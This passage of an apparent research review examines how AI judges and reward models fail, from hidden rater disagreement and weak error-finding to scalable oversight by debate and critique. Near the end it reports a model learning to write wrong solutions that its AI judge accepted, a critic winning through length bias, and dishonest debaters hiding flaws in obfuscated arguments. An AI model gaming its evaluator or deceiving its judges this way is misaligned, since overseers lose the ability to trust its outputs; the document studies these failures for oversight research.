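The scores can also rank replies in an order that the majority would reject. This happens when preferences depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as the raters' values. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 and called the missing information hidden context.

Suppose a user asks how to dispose of old fireworks. A chatbot could give full instructions, give general advice or refuse. Sixty percent of raters rank full instructions first, general advice second and refusal last. The other 40% worry about accidents and rank general advice first, refusal second and full instructions last.

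Full instructions win 60% of their comparisons with each of the other two replies, so their average is 60%. General advice wins only 40% of its comparisons with full instructions but all of its comparisons with a refusal, so its average is 70%. If each pairing appears equally often in the data, Bradley-Terry scores rank the replies by these averages, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The reward model therefore scores general advice highest, even though 60% of raters prefer full instructions to it.

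General advice might be a sensible compromise, but the developer did not choose this way of weighing the two groups, and removing refusals from the data would make full instructions rank first again. A developer who knew about the two groups could choose openly among a compromise, a majority rule and different answers for different users.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Zhang and colleagues tested how ordinary reward models scored the diverging pairs. One of their models, trained on averaged or otherwise combined ratings, predicted helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. When people agreed on the better reply in HelpSteer2, it scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average. When people agreed on a tie, the gap was 0.86. When raters strongly preferred opposite replies, the gap was 1.34, closer to that for an agreed preference than to that for a tie.

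Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem. The researchers tested whether a small difference in scores could at least identify the pairs with strong disagreement. They measured the probability that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49, no better than guessing.

Their remedy was to predict a distribution of rewards for each reply, with a mean μ for its average appeal and a standard deviation σ for how much people's opinions of it vary. If opinions of two replies vary independently, the probability that a rater prefers A is

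P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This still cannot separate a small difference in quality from a large difference of opinion if the data contain only votes for A or B. A mean difference of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 2 gives a 60/40 split, and so does a mean difference of 0.05 with a combined standard deviation of 0.2.

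Zhang and colleagues separate these cases by also using the strength of each preference. Their model treats a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie and a difference of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. In the first case, raters would be divided, with about 31% strongly preferring A and 16% strongly preferring B. In the second, more than 98% would call the replies tied, which suggests the choice hardly matters to them.

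The method identified strongly diverging pairs with a score of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy at predicting which reply people preferred. The earlier distributional method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, scored 0.549 and 0.573 and was much less accurate at predicting preferences. A third approach, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These scores are clearly better than guessing, but a developer who used these methods to find divisive replies would still make many mistakes.

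A predicted spread of ratings does not show why people differ. Raters guessing at the meaning of a contract can differ as widely as raters with opposing opinions about a joke.

Some newer AI judges routinely return probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read a rubric and give a probability for each permitted score without writing an explanation. These probabilities could in principle show that 60% of people would approve a joke. But a judge that has learned to predict the majority verdict of a 101-person panel should give approval a probability of about 98%, even though 40% of people would object.

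Jev's most confident errors suggest that its probabilities are a poor guide to whether people disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch took its 12 most confident errors from each of the six graded datasets with several raters. Of these 72 errors, 62 were on items where the raters had not all agreed. This doesn't prove that disagreement caused the errors, because complete agreement is uncommon on a graded scale and most items may have been split. But it does show that such a judge can be highly confident about items on which raters disagree. A developer who wants probabilities to represent the spread of opinion has to train and test the judge on individual ratings, because a pooled label doesn't preserve that spread.

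## How AI judges and reward models handle heavy information load

The second claim of the allocation hypothesis is that information load alone only weakly predicts an AI judge's mistakes. This looked wrong in 2024, when strong AI judges did little better than chance on hard reasoning problems. By early 2026, the best judges got nearly all of those problems right.

### Reasoning and expert knowledge

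The benchmark *JudgeBench* consists of 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got both right and wrong, pairing a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, style offers few clues about which is correct, so a judge has to find the error, which crowd workers short of time would often miss too.

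Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, and failed the pair if its two answers contradicted each other. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when prompted to work out its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. The researchers describe GPT-4o's result with the simple prompt as no better than random guessing, which is slightly harsh. A judge that guessed afresh each time would pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time, and would score 50% only if it kept its first guess when the order changed.

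Five reward models scored 59% to 64%. The order of the answers does not affect their scores, so for them chance really is 50%.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), four large open models averaged 70% to 77% when judging answers to school and college questions in Korean and English, but 36% to 59% on much harder science questions. Four reward models fell even further, from 73–81% to 10–27%. Son and colleagues suggest that the reward models were too small for the harder questions. But a model that couldn't tell the answers apart should score about 50%. One that scores 10% is choosing the wrong answer nine times out of ten, so something about the wrong answers must have led it to prefer them.

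Difficulty may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o wrote the answers in the harder set, while a much smaller model wrote those in the easier set, so the harder set's wrong answers may also have been more persuasive. The harder set also had only 99 pairs in each language.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026 on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons in which experts had said which answer they preferred. The table gives kappa for five of the judges:

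| AI judge | Released | JudgeBench (correctness) | MT-Bench (preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 95.6% of the JudgeBench pairs, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. These percentages cannot be compared with the 2024 scores because each judge here gave only one verdict per pair. *GRP* (2025) counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right, which changes the scores again. Norman and colleagues switched off the newer models' built-in reasoning, so those models might do better in normal use.

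In two years, AI judges became much better at finding errors but hardly any better at predicting which chatbot answer an expert would prefer. This is some of the best evidence for the allocation hypothesis, since it compares the same judges on both kinds of task. But experts disagree about preferences, which limits how high any judge can score on MT-Bench. The study has no matched human baseline, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o was already close to that limit. The JudgeBench questions have also been public since 2024, and some newer models may have seen them in training. JudgeBench raises the same suspicion about an older benchmark, where the best model reached 97% on reasoning tasks.

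Reward models have improved too. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether they prefer a correct answer when a wrong one looks more impressive. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark presents each answer in three styles, from plain to long and heavily formatted. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer is in a more elaborate style than the correct one. In 2024, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance on the hard comparisons.

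*RewardBench 2* makes guessing harder by offering four answers, of which usually only one is right. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, bring together scores on all three benchmarks:

| Grader | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as AI judge | 59.8% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AI judge | 64.8% | 74.5% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, as AI judge | 80.8% | 89.8% | 81.1% |
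| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), a reward model | 80.0% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 91.5% | 85.0% |

Skill-RM gives an ordinary AI judge a library of checklists, rules and tools to open when an item calls for them.

The Skywork model has only 8 billion parameters, the same number as its predecessor, which scored 62.3% on JudgeBench. Since the models are the same size, the gain of almost 18 points most likely came from better training data. The RM-Bench score is an average over easy, normal and hard comparisons. If the three count equally, a model that averages 92.8% must get at least 78% of the hard ones right, even if it is perfect on the others. The weakness seen in 2024 has therefore largely gone, although reward models still make more mistakes on reasoning than the best AI judges.

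### Long inputs

There is less evidence about length. A test of length alone would lengthen an item without making its answer less clear. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists LongJudgeBench, a benchmark for judging long outputs that compares judging procedures. But a longer output usually contains more claims and gives people more to disagree about, so a low score on long outputs wouldn't show that length was the cause.

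Chen and colleagues came closer to a clean test of information load while checking why their method worked. They pasted general judging resources, such as rubrics and checklists, directly into Qwen3.5-27B's prompt, and its average score on the three benchmarks fell from 83.9% to 81.0%. When they also pasted in material written for the specific item being judged, its JudgeBench score rose from 80.8% to 86.6%, but its RM-Bench score fell from 89.8% to 74.9%.

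The same model averaged 89.1% when it could open both kinds of material as needed, so it was able to use the information, but it did worse when it received everything at once. Information load may explain the drop. However, the added text was largely advice on how to judge, and some of that advice may have been wrong for the item. A test using irrelevant text of the same length would separate the two explanations.

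AI judges can do fairly well at grading the products of long tasks. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) evaluates AI agents on extended legal research and compares AI judges with the majority view of legal experts on individual rubric items. GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.715, and 0.705 after the researchers removed four questions on which nearly every answer received the same label, so easy questions do not explain the agreement. But the comparison doesn't vary length, and the judges work from a rubric that lists what to look for. Finding an unexpected error in a long report could be much harder.

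### Many constraints at once

A request with many constraints can be complex, ambiguous or both. Suppose a shop asks for a product description of at most 150 words that names five features, never mentions the price and sounds friendly. Checking the features and the word limit takes work, but each check has a definite answer. Competent raters may disagree about whether the text sounds friendly.

*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) treats complex instruction following as a single ill-defined task, which mixes complexity with ambiguity. FollowBench, one of the benchmarks it reviews, adds constraints one at a time, and nearly all the models did worse as the number of constraints grew. This shows that load affected the models that wrote the responses, but not whether the judges also made more mistakes.

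Zhou and Shbita report how much AI judges' scores vary on another benchmark, ComplexBench. When the same judge graded the same outputs repeatedly, the overall score changed by up to 2%. Switching between the English and Chinese versions of the data changed it by 2% to 4%. These differences are small, but individual verdicts may be less stable than the overall score, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A judge can also repeat the same mistake every time.

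Small error rates add up when a response has to pass every item on a rubric, as they do over the steps of a long proof. One wrongly failed item is enough to fail an otherwise good answer. *Legal Research Bench* chose GPT-5.4 as its judge partly for this reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa, at 0.726, but it wrongly failed items more than three times as often as it wrongly passed them.

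Reward models do especially badly here. Chen and colleagues report results on IF-RewardBench, where a grader ranks responses by how well they follow instructions. The measure is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that the grader puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order:

| Grader | Correlation | Pairs in the right order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, as AI judge | 0.513 | 76% |
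| Qwen3.5-27B, as AI judge | 0.411 | 71% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), a reward model | 0.133 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, as AI judge | 0.048 | 52% |

The Skywork model, which did well on the other benchmarks, is not far above chance here. Qwen3.5-27B does much better than Qwen2.5-72B, an older, larger model from the same family, so AI judges have at least improved.

Even a good grader can often choose the wrong answer when a prompt has only one constraint. In one part of *RewardBench 2*, each prompt has a single added constraint, such as answering without the letter "u". A program had checked which of the four answers complied. The Skywork model chose correctly 66.3% of the time, the best result among the leading models, but it scored 77.6% on mathematics and 96.7% on safety. Claude Opus 4 chose correctly 41.9% of the time, compared with 74.9% on mathematics.

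Checking a short answer for the letter "u" is easy for a person and neither ambiguous nor complex, but it is difficult for an AI judge, perhaps because language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters. The allocation hypothesis does not account for such items. Sending them to people would be wasteful, since a few lines of code can check them perfectly. Zhou and Shbita sensibly recommend using programs for constraints that a rule can decide and AI judges only for narrow questions of meaning.

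### Checking a text against its source

The strongest evidence against the second claim comes from summaries of news articles. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared which ratings were hard for people and which were hard for AI judges. They used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had each rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

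- Consistency: whether the article supports the summary's claims
- Coherence: whether the summary is well organised
- Fluency: whether the sentences read well
- Relevance: whether the summary covers what is important

Seventeen open models then rated the same summaries.

Cong and colleagues analysed the ratings with a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The version for ratings has more terms:

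ln(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the severity of the criterion, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from score c to the next one up. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the human and the AI ratings. The model gives an expected score for every rating that takes the rater's severity into account.

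The residual hardness of a summary on one criterion is the average distance between the actual and expected scores:

H = (1/R) × Σ |actual score − expected score|, summed over the R raters.

For example, suppose the model predicts that three raters will score a summary 4.2, 3.6 and 3.9 for coherence, and they score it 5, 2 and 4. The distances are 0.8, 1.6 and 0.1, so the residual hardness is their mean, 0.83.

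With four criteria, there were 6,400 combinations of a summary and a criterion. Cong and colleagues called a combination hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that panel:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

This is almost the reverse of what the allocation hypothesis predicts. The hardest criterion for the AI judges was consistency, which a rater can usually settle by checking the article, and the easiest was coherence, which leaves more room for taste.

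Small judges may be unable to keep track of the claims in a summary and compare each one with the article. All 17 models had between 0.8 billion and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading AI judges have. But size within this range did not explain the result. When Cong and colleagues limited the comparison to the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the gap on consistency grew slightly, to 26.2 percentage points.

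About half of each panel's combinations count as hard by definition, so the percentages show relative difficulty, not error rates. The 74.7% means that consistency was hard for the AI judges compared with their other criteria, but they could still have been steadier than people on all four criteria.

The model also assumes that a summary has the same underlying quality on every criterion. Suppose a well-written summary contains a serious falsehood, and all 17 judges correctly give it 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency. The model would predict a higher consistency score because the summary is good in other ways, so it would count the summary as hard to judge on consistency even though every judge got it right. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that residual hardness can reflect patterns missing from the model. They found that it tends to rise when raters disagree, but the relationship was weaker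 for AI judges than for people.

The low figure for coherence could also mean that the judges apply the same narrow standard of good organisation, which would make their scores predictable whether or not people use that standard. The AI judges that Mukherjee and colleagues tested similarly applied a shared standard of good language.

Another part of the study supports the second claim. Cong and colleagues tried to predict which combinations would be easy for people and hard for AI. Using the words of the article and summary as well as measures such as length, they ranked a random combination of this kind above a random other one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only simple measures, including length, compression and the number of sentences, digits and negations, they did so about 57% of the time. For judgments of consistency, the number of digits was among the most useful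 predictors, which suggests that the AI judges had trouble checking figures. No article was longer than 540 words, so the study provides little evidence about long documents.

### Errors on items where people agree

AI judges may appear to do badly on a complex item because the reference label is wrong. Two studies largely avoid this problem because their human raters agreed.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers came from GPT-2, a very small and old language model, and covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The average correlation between two people was 0.967. From that average, the formula for a held-out rater gives a correlation of about 0.98 between one person's scores and the mean of the other eight. The two AI judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with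 the human mean at only 0.275 and 0.340.

Disagreement between the raters cannot explain such a large gap. Answer length cannot explain it either, since half of the answers had 77 characters or fewer and controlling for length barely changed the correlations. The judges' scores were also very consistent across runs. LLaMA gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores were 23 points too high on average.

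Both judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. On mathematics, Qwen reached 0.51 but LLaMA only 0.03. Both read the same short answers, so they differed in ability but faced the same information load.

The near-perfect human agreement is surprising, given how much raters disagree in most other studies, especially about writing. Perhaps GPT-2's answers varied so much in quality that anyone could rank them, or perhaps the raters shared a scoring convention that the judges' written rubric didn't contain. Either way, the result applies to two small models and should not be extended to the leading judges.

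Son and colleagues planted factual errors in good Korean answers. They kept 54 altered answers in which three reviewers had all confirmed the error, then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evaluate them:

| Size of the change | Answers | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| A paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
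| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

The judges missed almost all of the smallest errors, even though changing one word does not lengthen the text. They did better when they could compare the altered answer with the original, finding 26 and 32 of the errors. The comparison probably helped them locate the errors, but they also reported a difference that did not exist in 13 and 16 cases.

The comparison favours the human reviewers. They checked marked passages, so they already knew where the error might be, and Son and colleagues had discarded another 34 answers in which the reviewers could not identify the error. Still, the experiment is a useful warning about factual mistakes in fluent, well-organised answers.

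### Load compared with the judge's ability

The simple Rasch model suggests why studies of load reach such different results. If ability is θ and difficulty is b, the chance of a correct judgement is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Suppose that extra steps raise an item's difficulty by 2 units. A judge whose ability exactly matched the original item would fall from 50% to 12%. A judge with 4 more units of ability would fall only from 98% to 88%. The same load that ruins one judge's verdicts can therefore make little difference to another's. (On a choice between two answers, guessing would keep the scores higher.)

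Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped the order of the answers. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of the MT-Bench pairs and 25% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts only a little over half as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. A judge that can find the error in an answer can base its verdict on that error in either order, but it may have no such basis for choosing between two decent chatbot answers.

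In *JudgeBench*, o3-mini also did better with more time to reason, scoring 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest on the same pairs.

The benchmark was hard for GPT-4o partly because the researchers had picked questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. When they built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own right and wrong answers, that model's score as a judge dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%. A fair test of Claude Opus 4.6 would use questions chosen the same way for that model, and its 95.6% on the old pairs does not predict its score on such a test.

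A model's ability to solve problems is only a rough guide to its ability to judge them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, but its two scores were far apart in coding, where it solved 88% of the problems and judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it, judging 75% of the pairs correctly and solving 59% of the problems. In *RankJudge* (2026), which tests judges on multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

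Whether the second claim holds therefore depends on the judge and the date. For the best judges of 2026, a long chain of reasoning is a poor predictor of failure on problems that GPT-4o failed. Complex items remain a serious weakness for small open models, and for many reward models given detailed instructions. It is still unclear whether length matters by itself. Developers who leave complex items to an AI judge should keep testing it on new and harder ones, because better models also make mistakes that are harder to find.

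## Debate, critique and decomposition as aids to human judges

Scalable oversight could weaken the allocation hypothesis's case for leaving complex items to AI judges. If AI systems do the reading and searching, people may be able to judge those items reliably too.

The best-known method is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

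### How debate narrows a question

In a debate, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains both systems to win this zero-sum game.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover weather, beaches, prices and flights, but the judge only has to check the claim about the passport service. If both debaters chose their strongest points, this exchange is evidence of how exchanges on the other points would have gone.

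The argument that debate leads to correct answers rests on four premises:

1. A wrong answer to a large question always contains a wrong answer to some smaller part of it.
2. An honest debater can find that part.
3. Lying is harder than refuting a lie, so honesty is the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim.
4. The judge gets the last, smallest question right.

Counting the prime numbers below a million shows how the premises work together. Alice states how many there are in total and how many are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

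Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes answers for the judge to check, the pair can solve the problems in NP, which is probably larger than P. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with limited turns. Real debaters are not perfect, and Irving and colleagues present this result only as an analogy.

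They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels.

### When the last question is ambiguous

In the theorem, the judge is a function that returns true or false for every statement, so the theorem does not cover cases where two competent judges could defensibly disagree.

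Debate can turn a complex question about the 300-page lease into an easy one. Alice says that the tenant must give 60 days' notice, and Bob says 90. Bob quotes the main clause. Alice quotes an amendment on page 290 that replaces it, and Bob claims that the amendment covers only shops. The judge reads one sentence on page 290, sees that the amendment covers every unit in the building, and declares Alice the winner.

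Now suppose Alice says the landlord made "reasonable efforts" to repair the roof, and Bob disagrees. Bob points out that the roof leaked for seven weeks. Alice replies that the landlord called three roofers within two days, but none was free until the following month. Bob says a fourth firm could have come within a week at double the price. Alice accepts this but says a reasonable landlord need not pay double.

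The debaters now agree on every fact, and the judge has had little to read. The remaining question is whether "reasonable efforts" include paying double for a faster repair, and lawyers could defend either answer. The debate has made the ambiguity easier to see, which would help someone write a clearer lease. But the verdict depends on the judge's own standard, and a different judge could choose the other debater. Training on many such verdicts would teach the debaters to predict the judge's opinions.

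Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the roof dispute, Bob could say that the lease leaves the point open, and Alice would have to find a passage that settles it. Debate could then identify ambiguous items as well as resolve complex ones. Setting the right standard is difficult, because debate becomes useless if a debater can win on every question by pleading ignorance.

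Debaters can also exploit ambiguous wording. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four, but each smaller count looks right if it includes 5. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a remedy called cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater at the time of each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. This catches a debater who switches between meanings, but it doesn't help when both debaters have stated their standards openly and the judge has to choose between them.

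### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail on complex items too. When Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It undermines debate's assumption that an honest debater can find the faulty part.

Their simplest illustration uses a large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can prove that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, a task so hard that some encryption depends on it. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. But in the physics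 debates, they found no easy way to tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw. A judge who checks a random step will find it sound 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for a correct argument. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, the judge would need to check 500 steps, so the debate would save little work.

The same problem affects decomposition, which splits a question into parts. If the answer to one part is wrong and nobody can tell which, the combined answer may also be wrong.

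In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing what the opponent has to do. One debater, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. After the last split, a person judges what remains. The prover gains if the estimate was off in the direction it named and loses if it was off in the other direction.

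In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being sound and still expect the whole argument to fail. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't point to a badly wrong estimate, so it gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, limit the prover's gain in this way without much more computing power than the prover has.

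This method also makes some correct arguments lose, because an estimator can defeat a delicate argument by slightly doubting each step. An honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps is wrong is much less stable. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability, and describes the method as mitigating the problem.

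This protocol also ends with a person who gives one fixed answer to each final question. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a dispute over new computer code, the final question is which version of a software library the company is running, which a person can look up. They argue that stability suits imprecise human judgements, because a stable conclusion does not depend too exactly on many uncertain claims. That should help when errors are spread across many small claims, but it wouldn't help with the roof, where everything depends on one contested standard.

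### Texts that the judge cannot read

Early experiments made questions complex for judges by restricting their access to a text. Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked judges questions about short stories but limited their reading time. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the stories from the judges completely. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael recalled hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue the two sides. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could ask them questions. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy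 better.

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues gave several explanations for succeeding where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the debaters knew much more than the judge.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with a text hidden from the judges, and found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. That year, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

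Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage over consultancy also shrinks when the judge can see the story. They infer that some of the original gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. Finding the right sentence in a long document is useful, but a judge who has it may still misjudge a difficult argument.

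### Facts outside the judge's expertise

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, rather than about a hidden text. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

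Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have achieved more than half of it, because they would have been right about 50% of the time. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to distinguish the two final scores with any confidence.

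A larger pool of judges, which included people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, gives a more reliable result. These judges were right 61.3% of the time. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, which were 27.6% of the total, were right 75% of the time. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges were still far more accurate without a debate than people were with one. That supports giving complex items to AI, but the comparison is unfair to the people because the study's design ensured that many of them started out wrong.

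### Critique

A critique is a simpler aid, in which an AI system points out flaws in an answer before the judge decides. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues tried this on summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues tried it on code written by language models. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critiques helped people find flaws but sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

Elasky and colleagues tested critique and debate with AI judges, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the strong model defended its answer with no critic. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

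| Task | Strong model | Judge | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

A single critique gave almost all of this benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critics in these pairs were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the objections instead of just repeating them. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after seeing a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test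 for both conditions before using critiques.

A critic can also make a judge harder to fool during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge to supply the reward. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic, which received more reward if the judge rejected the solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

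This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Lying was then easier than refuting a lie, at least for the critic. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way unless developers restrict the players. They list subjective value judgements among the tasks that need methods like debate, but their experiment used problems with an answer key.

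### Disputed claims with known answers

Public controversy can make a settled question look ambiguous. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about Covid-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Experts labelled each claim true or false by checking it against journal articles. People argue about these claims, but an informed rater can settle them, so they are complex rather than ambiguous.

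The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged each claim before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
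| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

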